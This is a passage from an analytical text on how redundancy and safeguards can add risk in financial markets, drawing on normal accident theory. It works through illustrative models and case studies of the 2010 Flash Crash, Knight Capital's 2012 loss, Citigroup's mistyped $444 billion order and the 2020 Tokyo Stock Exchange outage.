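Downer uses deliberately exaggerated numbers to show how cascading failures can make extra engines more dangerous. In the example, an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of an explosion is about 2.0 per cent and the chance that both stop without exploding is 0.8 per cent, so the total chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 per cent. With four engines, the chance that all of them stop without exploding is close to zero, but the chance of an explosion rises to 3.9 per cent. Boeing, using much more realistic figures, concluded that its 777 was safer with two engines, although Perrow once wrote that four are better than two.

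Sagan called both kinds of failure "common-mode error", which makes redundancy look worse than it is, because only the cascading kind can make a backup add more risk than it removes. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, and on this point the criticism seems fair.

### People who rely on the backup

A guard who knows that other guards are on duty may watch less carefully, which Sagan called social shirking. He observed that engineers' writing on reliability rarely considers it, because the theory of redundancy came from machines, and a pump runs the same way whether or not it has a spare. People at several layers of an automated market could shirk in this way. A trading firm may test a program less thoroughly because its broker checks every order, and the broker may be less strict because the exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices. Sagan offers no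 evidence from markets that this happens.

His remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people respond to protection by taking more risk. He cites research suggesting that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. His main case is *Challenger*. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, one of them a backup. On the night before the launch in January 1986, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters favoured a postponement because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had made both seals less resilient, and both failed.

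Vaughan explained the same decision by the gradual acceptance of a known fault. Sagan objected that this does not explain why the engineers and managers did not press harder to wait until the afternoon, when the weather was expected to improve. The managers' later statements show that the backup was part of their reasoning, but not that they would have insisted on a delay without it.

Financial regulators call overcompensation moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Anabtawi and Schwarcz (2013), in *Regulating Ex Post*, accept that it is a legitimate objection to public safety nets for failing firms, although they think the problem is manageable. Bookstaber had designed his proposed rescue pool with this problem in mind. The rescue would still let the firm fail, so its managers would have little reason to count on it.

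In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's reasoning with a computer simulation of a guard force. In the basic version, people notice after a delay that security is too low, officials hire guards, and security returns to the desired level. Ghaffarzadegan then added the risk of recruiting an infiltrator, which grew as the force became too large for its supervisors. Security then improved for a while but fell before reaching the desired level, so officials kept hiring guards until they reached the limit of their budget. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone caused no decline, but it meant that an infiltrator could easily do serious harm.

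The result depends on Ghaffarzadegan's stated assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent and suggests adding supervisors along with guards as a remedy. Ghaffarzadegan had no data from real sites, so the simulation does not show whether any real guard force has passed the turning point.

### Twenty firms and one price feed

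Many market safeguards, unlike backups, can do harm without failing. In another example with illustrative numbers, 20 firms have standing offers to buy a share. Each firm has a program that cancels its offers and halts its trading if the incoming prices look wrong, and each has a 5 per cent chance of halting on a turbulent day.

If the halts are independent, the chance that all 20 firms stop on the same day is 0.05 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 10^26. Five or more firms would stop on only about 0.3 per cent of turbulent days. If instead all 20 programs read the same price feed, and the feed is faulty on 5 per cent of turbulent days, then every firm stops on those days and the share has none of its usual buyers.

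Each firm halts equally often in both cases, and the 20 firms together average one halt per turbulent day. A regulator who inspected the firms one by one would find 20 sensible safeguards and could not tell the cases apart. Even if the common feed causes only a tenth of each firm's halts, all 20 firms still stop together on at least one turbulent day in 200.

When buyers leave, each forced sale lowers the price more. In the earlier example, the first forced sale by a fund with a leverage of 10 lowered the price by 0.5 per cent. If the departure of buyers doubled the effect of each sale, that first sale would lower the price by 1 per cent, as much as the original shock.

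Firms that use different data feeds can still share a trigger. Anabtawi and Schwarcz, citing the legal scholar Charles Whitehead, note that standard contracts and uniform rules can make firms respond to a shock in the same way at the same time. This is a problem for regulators, who usually improve a weak safeguard by requiring every firm to copy a good one. Doing so may protect each firm better while leaving the market as a whole less protected.

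Aircraft designers reduce this problem by measuring the same thing in different ways, for example by taking altitude from air pressure, radar and satellite signals. Trading firms could also compare prices from separate sources before halting. This would protect them from a faulty feed, but it would not help when prices really had fallen sharply, because every source would show the same fall.

### How many safeguards are too many

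Bookstaber applied Perrow's argument to regulation when he warned Congress about adding layers of rules to a complex market. He said that mandated safety measures had created the complications behind the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the loss of a ValuJet airliner. He did not explain the cases. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test, and the ValuJet aircraft caught fire in 1996 while carrying old emergency oxygen generators as cargo, so both accidents do have a link to safety. But three selected accidents don't show how often mandated safeguards cause trouble.

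A small model makes the disagreement more precise. Let the yearly chance of an accident be 10 per cent with no safeguards, and let each safeguard stop nine accidents in ten, independently of the others. With n safeguards, the chance that an accident gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1^n. Now suppose that any two safeguards can interact and cause an accident of their own, with a chance of 0.0005 for each pair. Since n safeguards form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the residual risk is roughly

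0.1 × 0.1^n + 0.0005 × n(n − 1)/2.

| Safeguards | Accidents that get past them | Accidents from interactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Risk is lowest with two safeguards, almost as low with three, and rises with each one after that. Each new safeguard has only a tenth as much risk left to prevent as the one before it, but it can interact with every safeguard already in place. The third lowers risk by 0.09 percentage points by preventing accidents, but its interactions cause accidents that add 0.10 points.

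The model supports Perrow less than it may appear to. Five safeguards are worse than two, but they still cut the risk to a twentieth of its original level. Seven would be slightly worse than one, and it would take 21 to be worse than none. The claim that the latest safeguard made a market more dangerous is therefore much weaker than the claim that the market would be safer without safeguards.

The best number of safeguards also depends on the chance of an interaction. If that chance were 0.00005 for each pair, three safeguards would be best, and at 0.000005, four would be. At 0.01, a single safeguard would be better than any combination. People who disagree about safeguards may therefore accept the same theory and differ only about this chance. Nobody appears to have measured it for a financial market. The model may also understate the risk from interactions, because it ignores those among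 three or more parts, and the accident at Three Mile Island required an interaction among four.

The least realistic assumption is that every pair of safeguards is equally dangerous. A limit on order size interacts little with a limit on a fund's borrowing, but two programs that both cancel offers when prices fall are likely to act at the same time, and each may set off the other. Regulators can therefore reduce the interaction term without having fewer safeguards, by choosing ones that have little effect on one another.

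### Safeguards that add slack

The model is also flawed as a description of markets because it assumes that safeguards only add interactions. Some remove interactions or give people more time to respond. For example, Perrow credits the rules that keep aircraft apart with loosening the coupling of air traffic control.

The earlier formula for forced selling shows where a safeguard could do the same in a market. A position limit, which caps how much of one asset a trader may hold, reduces the holdings in the formula, and a leverage limit reduces the leverage. At a leverage of 20, forced sales by the fund with $100 million of bonds initially made each price fall 1.06 times as large as the previous one, so the falls grew. Halving the fund's holdings would lower that ratio to 0.53, and the falls would shrink until they stopped. This works only if the other $50 million of bonds goes to owners who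 don't have to sell. If it goes to a second fund with the same leverage, the two funds' total holdings and the danger stay the same.

Bookstaber wanted safeguards of this type, and he recommended circuit breakers in the same testimony where he warned about layers of regulation. He said a halt would give firms under pressure time to negotiate with their creditors, look for cash and talk to their investors. The two positions are compatible because he objected to adding rules to a market whose debts and derivatives kept growing, while a pause or a leverage limit acts on the coupling directly.

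Bookstaber also liked simple rules. He ended his testimony by praising the cockroach, which has survived for hundreds of millions of years by running away from any puff of air. Such a coarse defence works even against dangers the cockroach has never met. But Bookstaber does not mention a drawback of using it as a model for traders. If every buyer withdraws in response to the same signal, sellers have nobody to sell to.

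Slack also has to be available when prices fall. The leveraged fund in the example sold bonds because it was already at its limit. If a regulator caps leverage at 10 and funds usually run at 10, any loss forces them to sell. Anabtawi and Schwarcz list regulatory requirements alongside margin calls as pressures that can make firms sell quickly. If the regulator instead lets leverage temporarily rise to 15 in a crisis, funds can absorb some losses before selling anything.

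Trading pauses have a similar weakness. A halt at one exchange gives its traders time to think, but sellers may move to another exchange or to index futures, where fewer buyers are waiting. The halt also removes a price that arbitrage programs rely on. Only market data can show whether pauses calm trading.

Anabtawi and Schwarcz argue from normal accident theory that no set of preventive rules will stop every failure, so regulators should also put more effort into safeguards that contain the failures that get through. They treat reducing complexity and loosening coupling as separate tasks, which is useful because a safeguard can help with one and hinder the other. A circuit breaker, for example, may loosen coupling by giving traders time, but it also adds complexity because they have to anticipate another rule.

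### Three questions about a safeguard

The arguments and examples suggest three questions to ask about any safeguard. Does it loosen coupling, by giving people time or by cutting a path along which losses spread? Does it share a trigger with other safeguards, so that many act at once? Does it protect its owner by withdrawing them from the market, which removes an offer that someone else may need?

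| Safeguard | Loosens coupling? | Shares a trigger? | Withdraws from the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of an order | Somewhat, by limiting the damage from one mistake | Rarely | No |
| Leverage limit with room to spare | Yes | Not until funds reach it | No |
| Leverage limit that funds have already reached | No, it forces sales | Yes, the falling price | No, but it adds sellers |
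| Circuit breaker | Yes, if linked markets also stop | Yes, by design | Yes, buyers and sellers together |
| Kill switch used on one faulty program | Yes, it stops the fault from spreading | No | Yes, one firm |
| Program that stops trading after a large price move | For its owner only | Yes, the price move | Yes, often many buyers at once |

No single feature is enough to make a safeguard harmful. A circuit breaker stops every trader on an exchange at the same moment, but because it stops sellers as well as buyers, nobody has to sell into an empty order book. Programs that all respond to the same price by withdrawing offers to buy are more worrying, because they act together while investors with margin calls or stop-loss orders still have to sell.

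The answers are judgements, like Perrow's placing of systems on his chart, and hindsight can distort them. After a crash, an investigator can easily conclude that a safeguard had tightened the coupling all along. The investigator can guard against this by answering from the safeguard's design and the rules in force at the time, before considering the outcome.

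## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the main US share indexes, already more than 4 per cent down on the day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Shares in some well-known companies briefly sold for a cent. Stop-loss orders, firms' internal limits, automatic halts in trading programs and pauses at two exchanges all took effect within half an hour, so the crash can be used to study several safeguards operating at once.

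The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares. They had something close to the flight recorders that Bookstaber found missing from earlier crises. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, the SEC analysed data on over 19 billion shares traded that day, along with the best offers for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond. The staff also interviewed trading firms about what they had done and why.

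### The sale of 75,000 futures

Trading opened amid bad news about European government debt, and at about 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply. The crash started in the E-Mini, a Chicago-traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Standing offers to buy E-Minis help the market absorb selling. By 2:30 p.m., before a large sale of E-Minis began, these offers had shrunk by more than half, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

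At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the group, but *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes a New York Times article in which officials identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial. The group used a program supplied by Barclays Capital, of the same general type as the pension fund's program described earlier, and chose the settings itself. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly the sale finished.

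In the previous twelve months, traders had made only two single-day sales of this size or larger in the E-Mini, one of them by the same group. For that earlier sale, the group traded partly by hand and partly with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The seller and the size were the same, and no crash followed the earlier sale. This doesn't prove that the program's settings alone caused the crash, since the market was also under unusual stress on 6 May.

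| Time (p.m., New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling E-Minis |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought; the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders pass contracts among themselves; the E-Mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange pauses E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
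| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares trade at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Many of the likely first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. As a group, they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Their net position seldom exceeded three or four thousand contracts, long or short, so they could absorb only about a twentieth of the sale before they had to start selling. From 2:41 p.m., they were selling alongside the fund.

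Their selling raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose, even if no more investors wanted to hold E-Minis. Suppose 1,000 contracts change hands in a minute and all of them go to investors who want to keep them. The program sells 90 in the next minute. If fast traders also pass another 1,000 contracts among themselves nine times, the volume is 10,000 and the program sells 900. The selling and the rising volume formed a feedback loop of the kind on Perrow's list. Nobody had designed it, and the fund's program and the traders' programs were each following their own rules.

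The loop was most extreme just before the low. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their net holdings. Standing offers to buy had dropped to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Anyone judging the market by its volume would have thought it unusually easy to sell in.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts. Longer-term sellers as a whole, including the fund, sold over 80,000 net, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. The gap of about 30,000 is smaller than the fund's own sales, so by simple subtraction the buyers could have absorbed everyone else's sales. This calculation overstates the fund's part in the fall, because the low price had attracted some of those buyers.

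The program sold the remaining 40,000 contracts between about 2:45 and 2:51 p.m., at more than twice its earlier average rate, while prices were rising rapidly. The speed of the selling alone therefore cannot explain the earlier fall, which also depended on a shortage of buyers. In the earlier arithmetic on forced sales, the price impact of each dollar sold had risen steeply by 2:45 and then dropped when buyers returned.

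### How the trouble reached individual shares

Arbitrage programs linked the Chicago and New York markets. As the E-Mini became cheap, they bought it and sold an equivalent amount of shares, or of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. SPY had fallen by more than 6 per cent by 2:45:27 p.m. The arbitrage helped keep prices consistent and provided some of the buying that Chicago lacked, but it added to the selling in New York.

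Individual shares then had a separate crisis, which got worse while the futures were recovering. Many of the firms that normally kept offers in the order books used programs that stopped when prices moved past a set threshold. These programs stopped at about 2:45 p.m., and people had to decide whether to restart them. They told the regulators they had considered whether the prices were errors, how the moves affected their profits and limits, and whether their systems could cope with the volume. Because so many kinds of security were falling together, some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

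Some firms resumed trading but offered to buy at lower prices or in smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Dealers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few offers left.

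The one-cent trades came from a rule meant to guarantee that there would always be a buyer. The rule required some market makers to quote continuously, but they could comply with stub quotes, offers so far from the market price that nobody expected them to trade. A market maker that had withdrawn could leave an offer to buy at one cent and an offer to sell at $100,000. Once the realistic offers were gone, market orders reached the stub quotes and were filled at both prices.

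Extreme prices affected only a small part of the market. About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 98 per cent of them at prices within 10 per cent of their 2:40 level. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from that level, and many of these trades filled small investors' orders. Prices recovered as firms checked their data and returned to the market, and the indexes closed about 3 per cent down on the day.

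### What each safeguard did

A data-integrity pause stops a firm's trading when the prices in its data feeds look wrong. A witness said in a statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that fast market makers use these pauses because they typically earn a small fraction of a cent on each share and depend on accurate data. Firms told the regulators that data integrity was their "number one concern".

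On 6 May many of the prices were real but had moved so far and so fast that they looked like errors. Pausing gave a firm's staff time to check them, which loosened coupling for that firm, but it also removed an offer to buy just as sellers elsewhere in the market needed one. The fall itself could trigger every firm's pause, so these firms could stop together without sharing a common feed, unlike the 20 firms in the earlier example.

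Internal loss and position limits had a similar effect. Firms that reviewed their limits after the pause had a reason to offer less. In the futures market, the fast traders' small holdings protected each of them from a large loss but also meant that they resold within minutes what they had just bought. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* adds that these firms generally used similar algorithms, so they pushed prices in the same direction. The limits probably spread the trouble, but it is hard to say how far, because the regulators do not report how many firms reached a formal limit and some may have preferred to hold little.

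Stop-loss orders clearly spread the crash. Suppose an investor owned a share priced at $40 and had left an order to sell if it fell to $36, expecting to lose about 10 per cent. The order determined when the share would be sold, but not at what price. If the higher offers to buy had gone by then, the share could sell for $20 or one cent. Each such sale could also trigger the next investor's order, with nobody available to reconsider whether that order still made sense.

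If a share's price moved too far too quickly, the New York Stock Exchange put it into a "slow mode", briefly suspending automatic trading in it so that more buyers or sellers could come forward. The pause applied only on that exchange, and orders could go to others where offers were scarcer. The regulators' staff report *Preliminary Findings*, of May 2010, treated this as a possible cause, and Euromoney quotes the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, as saying differences between exchanges' rules had made the disruption worse. The staff's final report did not treat the slow mode as a main cause.

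*"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011), an article in the Review of Futures Markets, gives times for three shares that support some caution about blaming the slow mode for the price falls. One share reached its lowest price nearly five minutes before it entered the slow mode, so the slow mode cannot have caused that low. Accenture entered the slow mode at 2:46:10 p.m. and traded at one cent 104 seconds later, and the third share kept falling for 83 seconds after entering it. In those two cases, sellers may have gone to exchanges with fewer orders, or the prices may have been falling anyway. The slow mode was meant to loosen coupling, but it did not stop the fall in either of these shares.

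There is a stronger case that the pause in Chicago worked. At 2:45:28 p.m., when standing offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, the exchange's Stop Logic function halted E-Mini trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further price falls. Some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The pause stopped both buying and selling, which interrupted the rapid passing of contracts between fast traders.

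The timing makes the pause a likely reason for the recovery in futures, but a fall of more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, might have attracted buyers at about that moment anyway. The pause did not extend to shares. Many firms' trading programs had already stopped, and more than two minutes after the futures market reopened, Accenture shares traded at one cent.

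### The cancelled trades

After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60 per cent or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. An investor who had sold a $40 share for a cent therefore had the trade cancelled, but one who had sold it for $20 did not, because that price was only 50 per cent away. An early SEC count found 286 affected securities, and the final figure was above 300. Some options exchanges also cancelled trades the next day.

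The risk that trades would be cancelled also gave firms a reason to stay out of the market during the crash. If a firm had bought 1,000 of the $40 shares at $15 and resold them at $38, it would appear to have made $23,000. But only the purchase would be cancelled, because only the purchase was more than 60 per cent away from the earlier price. The firm would then owe 1,000 shares that it did not own, and if it had to buy them at $40, it would lose $2,000.

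Firms told the regulators about this worry. A joint advisory committee to the two agencies also concluded, in comments the CFTC published, that unclear rules on cancelling trades added to traders' uncertainty, which made some withdraw and others sell. The exchanges chose the 60 per cent threshold only after trading had ended, so no firm could have known it at 2:46 p.m. The safeguard would have done less harm if the exchanges had announced a threshold in advance.

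### The dispute over causes

Before the regulators reported, commentators blamed the crash on a movement in the dollar against the yen, a hedge fund's large purchase of options, and quote stuffing, in which a trader floods an exchange with orders to slow competitors. The regulators attributed it to a large automated sale when traders were nervous, followed by a loss of liquidity in futures and then in shares. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

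Researchers have studied the role of fast traders most closely. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used the exchange's audit trail, a record of individual transactions, to compare E-Mini trading on 6 May with the three days before. A 2014 revision concluded that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediacy, or taking the available offers before slower traders could. The version published in 2017 reported that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

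This is probably the best evidence that the crash was a normal accident. A program that had behaved the same way on three ordinary days made things worse on the fourth because the market was different. An inspector who tested it beforehand might have found nothing wrong. But the study covers only one futures contract, so it does not show whether fast traders in shares also behaved as usual. The regulators found that some of them kept trading during the crisis in shares, while others cut back or stopped.

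Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, examined millisecond data on every order in the E-Mini's order book, including those that never led to a trade. They found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data, and built a simulation to show how a large sale in such conditions could cause a crash without any news. In the version published in 2017, they also pointed to delays in the data feeds. A firm that received a share's price by two routes, one of them late, would see two different prices, and its program might stop because the data looked faulty.

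The regulators accepted that data problems had led some firms to pause, but did not think these pauses were the main factor. Interviews support this view, since firms mostly described reacting to the price falls. Yet a trader who saw an absurd price could not easily have told a late feed from a real crash, so the interviews may not separate the two causes well. Timing does not settle the question either, because heavy trading can slow a feed, a slow feed can make firms withdraw, and fewer offers can lead to larger price moves and more trading. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) notes the paper's warning that causes are very hard to establish when nobody can fully reconstruct what happened.

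### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US authorities added market manipulation to their account of its causes. CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) reports that the CFTC filed a complaint on 17 April 2015 against Navinder Sarao, a London futures trader, and his company. The complaint accused Sarao of manipulating the price of the E-Mini. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

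Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large offers to sell a little above the market price. Other traders, seeing what looks like heavy selling, lower their own prices. The spoofer buys from them and cancels the false offers. On a day when traders are nervous, enough of these orders might also discourage buyers, so a spoofer could help set off a crash without making a large sale.

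CAIA points out that Aldrich and colleagues asked whether Sarao's orders caused the crash, not whether he had broken the law. They thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders were the cause, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, and doubted that the crash was a foreseeable consequence of the spoofing. The charges covered several years of trading, and on almost all of those days nothing like the Flash Crash happened. This suggests that spoofing alone was not enough to cause the crash, though the same argument applies to fast trading and very large sales. His orders may still have made a fragile market slightly worse.

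If a fraudster helped cause the crash, whether it could still be a normal accident depends on which part of Perrow's definition is decisive. Perrow argued that the 2008 financial crisis was not a normal accident because it involved knowing misconduct. By that standard, the flash crash also looks like a poor candidate.

The definition also depends on whether anyone foresaw the sequence, and Sarao's case differs from 2008 in this respect. He was cheating other traders in one market and needed that market to work to make money, so there is little reason to think he expected a share in New York to sell for a cent. The sequence involved the fund's settings, the fast traders' small holdings and the halts at other firms, none of which he controlled. Deliberate wrongdoing can be one of the failures in a normal accident, just as a faulty valve can, as long as the wrongdoer did not plan the result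 of the interaction.

This answer creates a problem for normal accident theory, whose central claim is about well-run systems. A market where a spoofer can operate for years before anyone charges him is not especially well run. If Sarao's orders were necessary for the crash, better policing would have prevented it, and the crash is weaker evidence for the theory's claim. If his orders made no difference, his case is irrelevant to that claim. The work of Aldrich and colleagues suggests that they made no difference, but does not prove it.

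### Reading one accident backwards

The Flash Crash leaves little doubt that a large sale, traders who hold small positions and firms that withdraw to protect themselves can together produce prices that no participant intended. The recorded times also ruled out the slow mode as an explanation in the case of one share. But a single accident cannot show how often such crashes will happen or whether markets with fewer safeguards would have fewer crashes.

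Hindsight creates a further difficulty because, as Perrow complained, investigators seldom check how often the same conditions did no harm. Suppose ten conditions might contribute to a crash, such as bad news from abroad, a very large order or a slow data feed, and each is present on one trading day in five, independently of the rest. Four or more will coincide on about 12 per cent of trading days, or about 30 days a year, and almost none of those days will have a crash. With twenty such conditions, the figure rises to 59 per cent. An investigator who considers enough conditions can therefore describe almost any accident as an interaction of several failures.

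The explanation of the Flash Crash has already proved easy to expand. When the regulators reported in 2010, the analyst Paul Zubulake told WatersTechnology for *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* that there had been no market manipulation. After Sarao was charged, manipulation could be added to the list of contributing causes. The explanation is hard to disprove because it can include any new cause without dropping an old one.

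The most convincing evidence about 6 May comes from comparisons with days when nothing went wrong. One comparison uses the same fund's earlier sale of the same size, and the other uses the fast traders' behaviour on the three days before. Both suggest that familiar actions became dangerous in unusual conditions. Neither includes a day with similar stress and no crash, which would show how much the interaction mattered.

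## Accidents in which a safeguard failed or made things worse

In the Flash Crash, most safeguards did what their designers intended, but their combined effect caused the trouble. In six other market accidents between 2012 and 2025, a safeguard failed or caused harm, or staff made a fault worse by trying to repair it. Regulators or company directors have published detailed findings on four of them. There is less evidence on the other two, both from late 2025.

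Perrow's two classes describe how failures combine, while negligence concerns conduct, so an accident in either class can also involve negligence. After any accident, someone can name a check that would have prevented it, so the lack of that check is weak evidence of negligence. A stricter test is whether the firm failed to close a gap after a rule, an earlier incident or its own practice elsewhere had given it reason to. A single slip by an employee does not meet this test, because people, like other parts of a system, sometimes fail.

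### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was a program that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 small orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

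The fault was in an old function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so would keep sending orders.

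In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on old code called Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code replaced Power Peg on all eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously.

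Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares first appeared, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Those positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so an automatic $2 million limit would have taken effect in about a second. The main monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Another control capped order prices but did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

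Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural response to trouble that starts with an update. But the old code was still on those servers and incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so all seven began to make the same error as the eighth. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, this could have multiplied the errors by eight. The SEC gives no figure for the increase.

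This part of the accident fits Perrow's account of complexity, because a sensible action had the opposite of its intended effect. Probably nobody foresaw the combination of a reused flag, a misplaced counter and a missed server.

Even so, the accident is best described as negligence. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 required brokers to have automatic limits on their total exposure. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. The lack of a limit on total positions matters more than the untidy code, because such a limit would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

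### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London broker had many of the limits that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives figures for how much of the order each layer of controls stopped.

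| Stage | Stopped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Trader loads the order | | $444 billion |
| Two limits in the order system that traders cannot override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading program | about $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | about $26 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10 a.m., 14 minutes after entering it. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount but only 0.3 per cent of the mistaken order. Within five minutes, one index of European shares had fallen to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

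The trading program also helped by giving the trader time to notice the problem. It was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, though this setting had little to do with safety. The program in the Flash Crash had no such schedule and sold faster as volume rose.

The warnings were much less useful than the limits. A pop-up window listed 711 messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 came from limits that the trader could not override, and the trader dismissed the other 646 without having to read them. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

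Human monitoring did not catch the problem in time. The team responsible for watching such orders was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's software had filtered out nearly all the alerts on this order. The FCA and the PRA both say that only eight got through, though the FCA calls them information alerts and the PRA calls them suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. During the sale, staff at the firm were checking news services to find out why the market was falling.

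The same broker had another accident in May 2018, according to the PRA. A client wanted it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million size limit. A monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted it, but did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. The first part of the purchase went through alone and pushed up the price, and the broker lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as intended, but it separated two orders that were safe only if executed together.

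The 2022 error was a mistyped order, a mistake traders have always made. It was plain negligence because Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total size of such orders since 2013, while the London desk had no such limit. The PRA found that a limit would have stopped the entire $444 billion, and it had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls in earlier years. Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended live orders when markets became volatile early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and had never reviewed it. The two regulators fined the broker about £61.6 million in total.

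### Tokyo's missing backup

The Tokyo Stock Exchange lost a whole day of trading on 1 October 2020 after a memory card failed. Its trading system kept shared files on two storage units, either of which could replace the other. The card in the first unit failed at 7:04 a.m., and the second unit should have taken over within 30 seconds. It took over only at 9:26, after staff and engineers from Fujitsu, which built the system, had tried several other commands.

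The *Investigation Report* (2020) by four outside directors of Japan Exchange Group, the exchange's parent company, explains why the second unit did not take over. That unit could take over immediately when it received a message that the first unit had failed, or 15 seconds after the first unit's regular signals stopped. The exchange had switched off the immediate method and relied on the slower one, which worked on older models. The manufacturer later changed the design so that, with the immediate method switched off, a failure message that arrived before the signals stopped disabled the slower method too. The first unit's failure message therefore prevented the second unit from taking over.

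The manufacturer had not recorded this change in its specification, so Fujitsu's manual was wrong and the exchange kept the old setting. Fujitsu and the exchange had tested the backup before launch, but only by cutting off the regular signals, and the second unit had taken over as expected.

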